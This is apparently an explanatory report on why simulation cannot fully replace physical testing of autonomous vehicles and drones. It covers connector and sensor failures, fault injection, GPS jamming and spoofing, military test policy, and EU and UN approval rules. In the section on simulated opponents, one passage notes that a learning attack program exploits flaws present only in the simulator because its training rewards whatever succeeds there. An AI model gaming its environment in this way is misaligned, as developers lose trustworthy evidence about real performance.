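On 25 July 2022, a 7.5-kilogram drone was helping the emergency services at a building fire in St Albans when it fell from 20 metres. It landed on waste land inside a cordon and injured no one. The AAIB's *Evolve Dynamics Sky Mantis* (2023) traces the fall to the connector between the drone and its battery, which still had 75% of its charge.

The connector spread the current across many pins, so when some stopped making proper contact, the others had to carry more. Heat in a pin rises with the square of the current, so if half the pins lose contact, each remaining pin carries twice the current and produces about four times the heat. This heat distorted the plastic, more pins moved out of position, and the process accelerated until the drone lost all power.

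The damage built up over several flights that day. The battery from a morning check flight was undamaged, the next had a small scorch mark, and the one after that had clear heat damage. The pilot changed batteries between flights without noticing the damage. The flight log showed rapid changes in voltage and current only in the last minute.

Nobody established why the first pins lost contact. The AAIB suggests that debris may have entered the open battery compartment or that a battery may not have been fully locked. The manufacturer considered wear, but its other drones had flown far more hours without this problem. The case is therefore clear evidence of progressive damage in use, but not of ageing.

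The same drone model had lost power in an earlier accident, covered by the AAIB's *Evolve Dynamics Sky Mantis* (2019), when vibration broke the electrical contact of a battery that the operator had not fully locked. The manufacturer then changed the latch so that users could see when it had locked, and the drone that fell in 2022 had the new latch. After 2019, a simulator could have included sudden loss of contact as a known fault. To predict the second accident, it would also have needed to model how current, heat and softening plastic affect one another inside a connector. In a simpler simulation that tracked only the battery's charge, the drone would have kept flying.

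### How fault injection works

Fault injection is the deliberate introduction of a fault to find out how a system responds. It lets developers test an old or broken vehicle without waiting for one. A test has five steps:

1. Choose a fault and its severity, such as the loss of every image from a camera.
2. Choose the place, such as the front camera's connection to the computer.
3. Choose when the fault starts and how long it lasts, such as one second from the moment the car pulls out to overtake.
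4. Run the scenario without the fault, and then with it.
5. Record whether the system detected the fault, how long that took, and whether its fallback, such as returning to its lane or stopping, kept it safe.

Timing matters because the same fault can be harmless on an empty road and cause a crash during a manoeuvre. In the one-second example, a car at 60 km/h covers about 17 metres without a new image from that camera.

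*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports results from a hardware-in-the-loop test bench called ADDT. A workstation runs the CARLA simulator and sends camera images to a separate embedded computer, which runs the driving software and returns its commands. The bench can delay images until the software treats them as lost, shift the assumed position and angle of a sensor, and flip bits in the embedded computer's main and graphics processors. The table shows how often the car completed three manoeuvres as it lost more camera images. The last row comes from tests that a language model wrote. Yuan and Kurdahi compared these with tests that engineers prepared by hand.

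| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
| Overtaking, automatically written tests | 94.8% | 85.3% | 71.7% | 62.3% |

Lost images caused nearly half the overtaking attempts to fail, but a developer who tested this fault only while the car was following another vehicle would conclude that the software tolerates it well. The bit flips did the most damage in the control software, which sends commands to the steering and brakes, and the least in the perception software.

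The language model reduced the estimated time to prepare each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. As intended, its tests ranked the manoeuvres in the same order of difficulty as the hand-prepared tests, but the success rates differed. With 10% of images lost, the success rate for overtaking was almost 8 percentage points higher in the model's tests, so they are better suited to finding weaknesses than to measuring them.

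The percentage of lost images also doesn't show whether the losses are scattered or come in bursts. If a camera takes ten images a second and loses 10% of them at random, the gaps are usually short. A loose connector might lose the same 10% in bursts of ten, each of which leaves the car without new images for a second. The software tools that Possenti and colleagues released can schedule faults in bursts. The tools contain 94 fault routines for cameras, lidar and radar, each with four levels of severity. The routines alter recorded sensor data, so these tests are open-loop.

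### What fault injection cannot supply

Fault injection tests only the faults that someone has listed, and listing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 94 routines form 4,371 pairs, or almost 70,000 if each fault can have any of four severities. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes for each run on their bench, including set-up, so testing every pair at every combination of severities in a single scenario would take 1.6 years of continuous running. Pairs matter because faults can make each other worse. Fog, for example, hides targets that an ageing lidar could otherwise only just detect.

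Fault injection also doesn't show how often a fault occurs. A simulator or test bench can estimate the probability that a fault causes an accident, but as with the driving situations in the second section, analysts have to multiply this by a frequency from physical data. If the frequency is wrong, the estimated risk is wrong by the same factor. For example, if a camera loses a tenth of its images once in 10,000 hours of driving rather than once in 100,000, the risk from that fault is ten times as high.

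### When two sensors fail together

Designers often guard against failures with redundancy, in which two parts do the same job so that one can take over from the other. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, a probability of 10⁻⁵ in any hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply. The probability of losing both in the same hour is then about

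0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁷

With shared causes included, the rate at which a car loses both sensors is 5,000 times higher than if the sensors failed independently. In a fleet of 5,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, one car would lose both sensors about every 40 days instead of about once in 550 years. A third sensor of the same kind would hardly help if the shared causes disabled it too.

The 5% cannot come from the simulator, because it is one of the simulator's inputs. If the program makes each sensor fail at random and separately, the results will show independent failures. Engineers can add a shared power supply to the model, but they then need to know how often that supply fails in real vehicles. They also have to think of other shared causes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists clocks, calibration procedures and processors among the things that redundant sensors may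 share. A bad production batch, or a technician who makes the same mistake on both sensors, would not appear in the vehicle's design.

Separate parts can also fail together because one damages the others. In August 2023, the VA-1X, an electric aircraft with several motors, was on a remotely piloted test flight when a propeller blade came off after its adhesive bond failed. According to the AAIB, the unbalanced propeller broke the structure that held it and damaged the wiring, which cut the thrust from two other motors. A calculation that treated the motors as independent would have given this combination of failures a probability close to zero.

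A fleet operator can estimate the shared fraction from physical failure records, but collecting enough of them takes many hours of operation. If 5 of 100 recorded failures of one sensor also disabled the other, the 95% confidence interval for the shared fraction runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting those 100 failures takes 10 million hours.

### Physical tests of ageing

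Hardware-in-the-loop tests use real electronics, but the unit on the bench is usually new and cool, and its connectors don't move. Engineers test how well it withstands use by putting it on a vibration table or in a temperature chamber. Repeated heating and cooling makes materials expand and contract by different amounts, which can crack solder joints and loosen contacts. The unit has to be running during the test, because a faulty contact may work again as soon as the shaking stops.

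Accelerated ageing uses harsher conditions to compress years of use into weeks. For damage caused by heat, engineers often use the Arrhenius equation, which gives the acceleration factor as

A = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant. E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly heat speeds up a particular kind of damage. Suppose a part normally runs at 55°C and the team tests it at 125°C. With an E of 0.7 electronvolts, A is about 78, so 1,000 hours in the chamber represent almost nine years of use. With an E of 0.5, A is 22, and the same test represents two and a half years.

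That difference can decide whether the evidence supports a claim. If ten sensors each complete the 1,000 hours without failing, the zero-failure formula from the second section gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 260,000 hours with the higher E. With the lower E, the limit is about one in 75,000 hours, which is too high to support the one in 100,000 hours assumed for the redundant sensors. The team therefore needs physical evidence for E as well, usually from tests at several temperatures.

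The extrapolation also assumes that the same kind of damage occurs at both temperatures. Plastic that softens at 125°C may never do so at 55°C, while rust and vibration damage may not appear in a hot, dry chamber. The zero-failure formula assumes a constant failure rate, but parts that wear fail more often as they age. Running ten new sensors for 1,000 hours each therefore does not provide the same evidence as running one for 10,000 hours.

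Long runs on complete vehicles avoid the extrapolation and include faults that nobody listed, but they don't always show what caused a fault. In the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a drone on a validation flight ignored its geofence, and the operator deliberately ended the flight. The operator found that the navigation module under test was faulty, but not whether the fault was in its hardware or software.

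Fleets collect the most operating hours. In August 2025, the left rear wheel came off a Waymo car driving itself through Los Angeles at 22 mph in clear weather, according to Waymo's filing to NHTSA, as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025). The filing gives no cause. Platform Aeronaut also records that a front wheel came off another Waymo car in Austin three months earlier. Neither report shows that wear was responsible, but together they justify adding wheel loss to the list of faults to inject, and they help to estimate how often it happens.

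Maintenance records add the age and condition of parts that have not yet failed. But if an operator replaces every brake pad at 30,000 miles, its records contain no data on pads at 40,000. A safety claim based on those records holds only while the operator keeps to that schedule.

### Models that track wear

Some engineers argue that a simulator does not have to assume the hardware is new. If a digital twin receives live data from its physical original, it can change as the original wears. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025) describes twins that represent the health of a vehicle's components, so that the operator can repair a part when it needs it. A developer could use the same data to test the driving software in simulation with the brakes and battery in their current condition.

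The evidence is strongest for batteries, whose voltage, current and temperature are already monitored. *Digital Twin AI* (2026), a review of the field, cites neural networks that predict the degradation of lithium-ion batteries in real time. *A Systematic Review of Digital Twin-Driven Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering* (2025) describes a system that predicts a vehicle battery's health in the cloud from data the vehicle sends. The same review also covers a digital twin of a car's braking system that predicts brake-pad wear. This twin represents a single wheel and a brake booster, and its developers did their statistical analysis on simulated data, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with worn pads from real cars.

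Even a working digital twin may not closely match the hardware it models. *Implementation of an Electric Drive Digital Twin in a Networked Test Lab* (2026) describes a twin that exchanges data with a real electric motor in both directions and estimates the load on it. The paper concludes that the twin's deviations from the sensor data still need to be reduced. The motor was in a laboratory, where engineers can measure far more than on a vehicle in service.

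Live data can reveal some hardware problems. Tesla, for example, identified the cars in its recall from manufacturing records and camera angles recorded on board. For gradual changes that a sensor measures directly, such data answers the objection that simulators test only new vehicles, and regulators can monitor it once a system is in operation.

A digital twin can't track what the vehicle doesn't measure. In March 2025 a Tekever AR3 drone suddenly pitched down and crashed at Aberporth Airport in Wales. Its manufacturer concluded that a servo, a small motor that moves a control surface, had probably failed. According to the AAIB, the drone recorded the commands sent to its servos but not the positions they reached. A twin given that data would have moved its simulated control surfaces as commanded and continued to fly.

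Some measurements also have more than one explanation. If a car slows less than expected when it brakes, its pads may be worn or the road may be wet. If the digital twin uses the wrong explanation, it will simulate both the brakes and the road incorrectly. Engineers have to take the wheels off a sample of cars and measure the pads to find out how often this happens.

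## Why can simulation not settle how a system behaves under jamming and spoofing?

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Simulation cannot settle how a system behaves under either because people cause the interference and can change it once they see how the system responds. Unlike fog, an opponent looks for whatever the test team left out. Even if the opponent never adapts, the effect of interference depends on details of the antenna, the receiver and the terrain that are hard to model.

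### What autonomous systems take from radio

Drones depend on radio more than most machines. A typical small drone uses satellite navigation, such as GPS, to hold its position and find its way home, and a radio link to receive commands and send back video. Many self-driving cars are less affected by losing the satellite signal because they can locate themselves by matching camera and lidar data to a stored map. But they may rely on radar to measure the distance and speed of other vehicles.

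| Signal | What it supplies | Effect of jamming | Effect of spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Position, speed and time | The receiver loses its position, or finds it only intermittently | The receiver reports a false position or time as genuine |
| Command and video link | The operator's instructions and view | The system falls back on a programmed response | The system may accept a false command, unless it can verify the sender |
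| Radar | Distance and speed of objects | Detection range shrinks | Objects appear that do not exist, or appear in the wrong place |

Losing one signal can disable the response to losing another. Many drones fly home when the command link fails, but they need a position fix to do it. If interference disrupts both signals, the drone may have to land where it is, or hold a heading without being able to measure how far the wind has carried it. Simulating each loss separately will not reveal this problem.

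Errors in time can matter as much as errors in position. A car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second. If a false satellite time shifts the camera's timestamps by a tenth of a second relative to the lidar's, the software may place the same pedestrian in two places.

Radar loses range gradually as noise in its receiver rises. An echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, because the signal spreads on the way out and again on the way back. Sixteen times as much noise therefore halves the range at which the radar detects a given object.

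### Why satellite navigation is fragile

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their main civil signal reaches the ground at a specified minimum of about −128.5 dBm. This unit counts decibels (dB) from one milliwatt, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so the receiver gets little more than 10⁻¹⁶ watts. In free space, with nothing in the way, a signal of wavelength λ loses

20 log₁₀(4πd/λ) dB

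over a distance d. For GPS, λ is 0.19 metres. A source 10 km away that transmits one watt (30 dBm) equally in all directions loses about 116 dB and arrives at −86 dBm. That is 42 dB above the satellite signal, or about 16,000 times as strong.

This calculation explains the fragility, but it does not predict how a particular drone will behave. A GPS receiver can use a signal weaker than the surrounding noise because it can pick out the known pattern of the satellite's transmission. It can therefore tolerate interference stronger than the signal, up to a limit that depends on its design. In free space, received power falls by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance, so a simulator that overstates the receiver's tolerance by 20 dB will predict an affected zone with a tenth of the true radius and a hundredth of the true area.

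The antenna also affects the result. It usually sits on top of the vehicle and receives best from overhead, so it picks up less interference from near the horizon. When a drone banks, the antenna tilts with it and loses some of that protection until the turn ends. More elaborate antennas combine several elements to suppress signals from the direction of the interference, but their performance depends partly on the airframe around them.

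Terrain can block interference completely or suddenly let it through. Over smooth ground, the line of sight between two antennas 2 metres high ends at about 12 km. Raising one of them to 120 metres on a drone extends it to about 51 km. A drone can therefore have good reception at take-off and lose it as it climbs, but a simulator with a flat map and a fixed circle of interference does not show this change.

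### From a lost position to an unsafe action

A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its movement from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. But a constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. If a is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the drone's estimated position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five.

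A drift of 450 metres may do no harm over open farmland, but next to an airport it could put the drone in the path of an aircraft. The outcome also depends on whether the software makes the drone land, wait or carry on. Comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored images of the ground can limit the drift, but fog, darkness and glare then become navigation problems too.

Spoofing may never trigger the fallback, because the receiver still reports a position. Navigation software commonly compares that position with the inertial sensors' readings and rejects it if the two differ too much. If a false position passes the check, the drone steers by it and its log shows a normal flight.

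Simulation is useful for the later steps in this chain. A developer can remove the satellite signal at any moment in thousands of simulated flights and check whether the drone still lands safely. But intermittent reception can be worse than total loss, because the software may switch repeatedly between satellite and inertial navigation and pick up a bad position each time. Tests of total loss therefore do not cover every jammer, and spoofing has no obvious worst case to test.

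### Why an opponent differs from the weather

The second section's estimates multiply the failure rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs. Let f(a) be the probability that a system fails under condition a, and p(a) the share of operating time in which that condition occurs. For weather, the overall failure rate is

Σ p(a) f(a)

and weather records can supply p(a). An opponent chooses a after studying the system, so the failure rate moves towards

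max f(a)

A drone that copes with 19 of 20 kinds of interference would fail 5% of the time if all 20 were equally common. But an opponent who discovers the weakness will use only that kind, and the failure rate approaches 100%. Once engineers fix the weakness, the opponent has a reason to switch, and the frequencies change again. Importance sampling does not help, because it reweights results to match the natural frequency of each kind of interference, and here there is none.

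The worst result under jamming and spoofing depends on everything the opponent is able to do, and the test team knows only part of that. Armed forces keep their electronic warfare equipment secret, and whatever the team's own government has learned about it may be classified. Even if the simulator perfectly reproduces every attack the team knows about, the worst result among those attacks can't be worse than the worst among all possible attacks, so any error from the missing attacks makes the system look safer than it is.

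A real opponent may lack the time, equipment or information to find the weak spot. In that case, the true failure rate lies between the average and the maximum, but a certifier cannot reliably calculate where.

Physical evidence can also go out of date when an adversary adapts. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare, it hit 6% of the time.

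### Can a simulated opponent adapt too?

One reply is that the simulated opponent can learn too. The researchers described in the second section did something similar when they trained a neural network to make hostile manoeuvres in traffic. A developer could train a program to disrupt a drone's simulated navigation, improve the navigation to resist the attacks that worked, and repeat both steps many times.

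A learning opponent does answer the objection to fixed scenarios, because it can find combinations that nobody listed. The developer can rerun the test before every software release. Each failure gives engineers something specific to check on a real receiver.

However, the program can use only the actions its makers gave it, and it attacks a model of the receiver. Real opponents can recover crashed drones and test attacks on the receiver itself, which lets them find hardware weaknesses missing from the model. The program will also exploit any flaws that exist only in the model, because its training rewards whatever succeeds in the simulator. The developer may then spend months hardening the software against tactics that would never work outside the simulator.

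A failure in such a contest is therefore much more informative than a pass, which shows only that one learning program, with one set of actions and limited training time, found no way to make the system fail.

A physical test range has a related weakness. The team running the jammers there is not the enemy, and it has fewer kinds of equipment than a simulator can represent. Testing on the range can remove doubt about the antenna, the receiver and the terrain, but not about what an opponent will do next. The only remedy for that is to monitor the system in use and retest it as tactics change.

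Engineers who want to move civilian test methods into defence face the same gap. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) take the relevance of civilian technology as given in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss. They ask what developers must add, test or harden before anyone can trust that technology under attack. Andrea Stocco, a co-author, also worked on the model-car and MultiSim experiments described earlier. Sofia and colleagues want adversarial testing and pilots of jamming-resistant communications in 2026 and 2027, and place validation under real operational conditions in 2029 and 2030.

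### From a cable to the open air

Engineers can make the radio environment more realistic in stages between simulation and the battlefield. The simplest stage is a form of hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a signal generator imitates both the satellites and the interference and sends the signals to a real receiver through a cable. Almost nothing radiates, so the test does not disturb other radio users, and engineers can repeat it exactly. The test measures how much interference the receiver tolerates, and this measurement replaces the most uncertain number in the simulator. But the cable bypasses the antenna, so engineers still have to calculate what the antenna would have picked up.

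Testing in a shielded chamber includes the antenna again. Metal walls keep the signals inside, and absorbent foam on the walls suppresses reflections. The team can put a complete drone in the chamber and turn it so that the interference reaches it from different directions. The test can also reveal noise from the drone's own motors or computer near the antenna. Most chambers are too small for a normal flight, and none includes real surroundings such as a valley or a city street.

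On an open-air range, the drone flies over real ground while transmitters interfere with its signals. This is the only one of these tests in which reception, movement and the software's decisions affect one another as they would in use. Range time is scarce, though. Anyone close enough can also record the transmissions, so armed forces have a reason not to use their most sensitive equipment there, and the test may leave out the interference that matters most in a war.

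Teams can also record signals on a test range and replay them through a cable, but the test is open-loop, so the signals stay the same even if new software changes the drone's route.

The law restricts open-air jamming and spoofing tests because aircraft, ships and emergency services use the same signals. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission enforces a ban on private companies operating jammers. The armed forces can jam signals for tests and training, but they must coordinate with the civil authorities, and the aviation regulator warns pilots of planned GPS tests. Most civilian developers therefore need a government to host their tests. Norway does this at Jammertest, a yearly event on the island of Andøya that began in 2022, where the authorities transmit jamming and spoofing signals and companies bring their own receivers.

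### Drones and weapons in Ukraine

Several American systems passed tests at home and then failed in Ukraine. In 2022, the US Army chose a drone from the Californian company Skydio for short-range reconnaissance, after comparing prototypes from several makers. Skydio later sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that Russian electronic warfare had sent them off course, that many never came back, and that the company had started work on a new design.

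That same month, William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, described a ground-launched version of an air-dropped weapon that the United States had developed quickly for Ukraine. It did not work there. He named electromagnetic interference as one cause, along with dirt and the way crews had to use the weapon. He said soldiers tried it about three times and then put it aside.

These accounts come from officials, companies and journalists in wartime, and rarely give the number of flights or separate jamming from other causes of failure. They show that a physical test can give false confidence if it leaves out the opponent, but not that a simulator misled anyone, because the developers had also run physical tests.

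In a four-day US trial in Alaska in June 2025, manufacturers flew prototype attack drones at targets while soldiers tried to stop them electronically. The New York Times reported that one drone missed by about 80 feet, another nosedived at launch and another hit a mountain. Jamming may not have caused the nosedive, so even a trial designed around electronic warfare may reveal more basic faults first.

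Both sides in Ukraine have responded to jamming by making drones less dependent on radio. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives two examples from 2025. Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can operate without a radio link and can reportedly select and attack targets by itself. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian strike on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the targets, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing contact. Sofia and colleagues cite evidence that AI navigation has made drone missions considerably more effective.

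Making a drone less dependent on satellite signals and radio links helps it withstand jamming, but gives the test team more decisions to check. A drone that navigates by camera doesn't need a satellite signal, but it must recognise the ground in fog, snow and smoke, and an opponent can try to deceive the camera with decoys. If the drone can also attack without a link to its operator, the operator has no chance to correct a mistake.

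The pace of change is another obstacle. Sofia and colleagues conclude from the war that rapid software updates can affect battlefield results within months. A year-long test campaign may therefore finish after both the software and the interference have changed.

### Interference with civil aircraft and ships

Most civil operators that encounter interference are not its target. The airline association IATA reported in June 2025 that losses of GPS signal on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency counted 55 reports of satellite navigation interference in 2023 and 733 between 1 January and 28 August 2025.

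Ships have lost the signal and have also received false positions. On 17 June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz, where interference was affecting hundreds of ships a day. Reuters reported that tracking data had placed the Front Eagle on land in Iran two days before the collision. The United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement, so it is not clear that interference contributed.

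Spillover from jamming and spoofing recurs around the same conflicts, so the developer of a civil delivery drone can map the interference, measure its typical strength and simulate it. But the people transmitting can change their equipment or move it overnight, for reasons that have nothing to do with the drone. A map from last spring is therefore much weaker evidence about next spring's interference than a rainfall record would be about next spring's rain.

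A crew can also notice that a position makes no sense and switch to another method of navigation. An autonomous ship or aircraft needs software to do this, and records from crewed vehicles don't show how often that software would succeed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on testing autonomous weapons starts from the premise that opponents adapt. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department first issued the policy in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The policy does not cover unarmed vehicles, such as reconnaissance drones, however autonomous they are.

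The January 2023 text requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications, so a developer can't excuse a mistaken attack by saying the enemy caused it. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

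If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it has to stop or ask an operator before continuing. Jamming can cut the link it would use to ask, and a test without interference would not show whether the weapon then stops.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the officials check that plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. At the second, they check the tests themselves, along with evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly and that someone will monitor changes in its environment. The approval assumes certain enemy countermeasures, so an approved weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures its makers expect differ enough to fall outside the original approval.

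The policy gives simulation a narrower role. When engineers change the software after the first operational tests, the Department of Defense calls for modelling and simulation "whenever feasible" to confirm that critical safety features still work. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, the Pentagon's test director can order additional testing. The directive sets no maximum failure rate and does not specify which tests must take place in the open air, so the testing required depends largely on how officials interpret "realistic".

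Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles do not need the senior reviews, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews for other weapons in urgent cases. The waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing, but a weapon fielded in a hurry will usually have had less time for tests.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Just Security's article, written during the 90 days, describes the update as pending. Any revised text would replace the 2023 requirements. The White House also asked for standard methods of testing military AI and for plans for an AI test range,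 if Congress provides the money.

Pentagon leaders now put more weight on performance in the field. In an October 2026 letter about Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, two officials wrote that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the department expands. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promised that no system would be "declared ready on paper", but the letter does not specify when operational testing will start. Combat supplies the real opponent that every other test lacks, but it also exposes the weapon's users and any civilians nearby to the risk of failures that earlier tests could have found.

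Monitoring after deployment is the part of the policy that deals most directly with changing tactics, but practice is uneven. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them still at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

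## What do regulators ask of a simulator, and what must still be tested physically?

Regulators require manufacturers to justify using a simulator as safety evidence, and most also want tests with a real vehicle. The European Union's rules list physical tests that simulation may not replace, while the newer United Nations rules leave more to the approval authority. Neither sets a figure for how closely a simulator must match reality, so each manufacturer proposes its own.

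### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two texts on automated driving systems: UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR). They share a technical foundation but differ in legal force (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play*, 2026). R185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. These countries will probably include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. The GTR is a template for a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

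R185 is not yet in force. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and R185 takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of about a month.

Under both texts, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning its own procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risks throughout the vehicle's life. It must also submit a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real-world driving, and the simulation tools must meet credibility criteria. A co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and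 pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

Late amendments to the GTR, summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A manufacturer using the simulator from the first section, in which rain changes only the picture, would have to state that the toolchain does not cover braking on wet roads. An assessor could then reject any simulated wet-road stop in the safety case without running a test, but the requirement works only for limitations the manufacturer knows about.

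After reviewing the manufacturer's tests, an authority can check them with confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for guidance on paragraph 8.3.3.1 of R185, would allow confirmatory tests to be virtual if they stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. A test of wet braking, for example, could not be virtual if the toolchain's documented scope excludes wet roads. A confirmatory test's scenario can lie inside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), at its boundary or outside it. The full guidance document is due for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) list of UN papers.

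The GTR also contains detailed rules for confirmatory track tests, but UNECE notes that the rules apply only when someone conducts or requires them. Sidley likewise reads the draft GTR to mean that authorities "may" require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

A virtual confirmatory test can reveal a fault in the driving software, because the authority may choose a scenario that the manufacturer has not tried. But if the authority uses the manufacturer's toolchain, the test will repeat any fault in the simulator rather than reveal it. For example, if the toolchain gives wet roads too much grip, the simulated car will stop in too short a distance in both the manufacturer's tests and the authority's.

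### The physical tests in European law

Until the EU takes up R185, manufacturers of fully automated vehicles need approval under Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation covers automated valet parking and vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route. Annex III sets out how authorities assess a vehicle. Part 3 prescribes physical tests, and Part 4 covers the credibility of simulation.

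A manufacturer may use simulation to support its safety concept, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or in traffic. It must show that the toolchain is valid for the scenario concerned and that its results correlate with those of physical tests. The European Commission does not allow simulation to replace the tests in Part 3.

Those tests cover ordinary driving, such as keeping and changing lanes, and collision avoidance, such as reacting to a vehicle that cuts in. The test site must suit the vehicle's ODD, and the authority chooses combinations of speed, target and road layout. The Commission's research service gives guidance on the tests that authorities carry out (JRC, 2025).

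Part 2 of the annex adds further physical checks. The authority tests selected functions on a track and observes how the vehicle behaves in real driving conditions, including whether it obeys traffic rules. It also uses the fault injection described earlier on a real vehicle, applying the signals that a failed unit would produce to check the response to a fault in any individual unit.

One of the regulation's scenarios shows why grip matters to compliance. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is at least

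v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles and β is the automated vehicle's maximum deceleration, assumed to be 6 m/s² if everyone on board is seated and belted. The automated vehicle takes ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. When v is 60 km/h, the formula gives 1.64 seconds.

The requirement applies regardless of environmental conditions, but a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 limits deceleration to 3.9 m/s². If a slower vehicle cuts in 1.64 seconds ahead on such a road, the automated vehicle will hit it with a speed difference of about 35 km/h, even with full braking. To comply, the software has to detect the wet road and slow down before another vehicle cuts in.

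Part 3 includes far too few tests to establish the overall level of risk. The regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death. An approval therefore combines a small number of physical tests with far more evidence from the manufacturer, much of it simulated.

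### What changed in March 2026

The current consolidated version of the regulation dates from 24 March 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took effect. The amendment left Parts 3 and 4 unchanged. In Annex III it replaced only a diagram of turning distances and a paragraph on suppliers and other partners. It also revised several definitions and widened the scope for valet parking, which no longer has to take place in a predefined parking facility.

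Its main addition is Annex V, which sets requirements and tests for automated valet parking. Fully automated vehicles could previously enter the EU market only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The Commission plans to lift that limit for valet parking first, and wanted more detailed tests before doing so.

Under Annex V, the vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anything in its path in the direction of driving. In one test, the team takes the smallest object that the system must detect and places it at up to eight positions, including behind a curve on a ramp. The vehicle must stop before reaching the object and continue once it is removed. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria, which gives it more control than it has over a simulator's tolerances. However, the manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object,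 so the difficulty of the test depends partly on that choice.

### How a credibility assessment works

Part 4 of Annex III breaks credibility down into five properties. The table applies each one to a braking simulator.

| Property | What the assessor wants to know | Example for a braking simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the toolchain do, and what risks come with using it? | It can calculate a stop in a straight line, but not a skid on a bend |
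| Accuracy | How well do its results reproduce measured data? | Simulated stopping distances are close to those on a track |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Every wheel receives the friction value of the road beneath it |
| Usability | What training and procedures do its users need? | Engineers know that they must lower the friction when they switch on rain |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the ODD and the safety claim? | If the claim includes wet roads, so does the validation |

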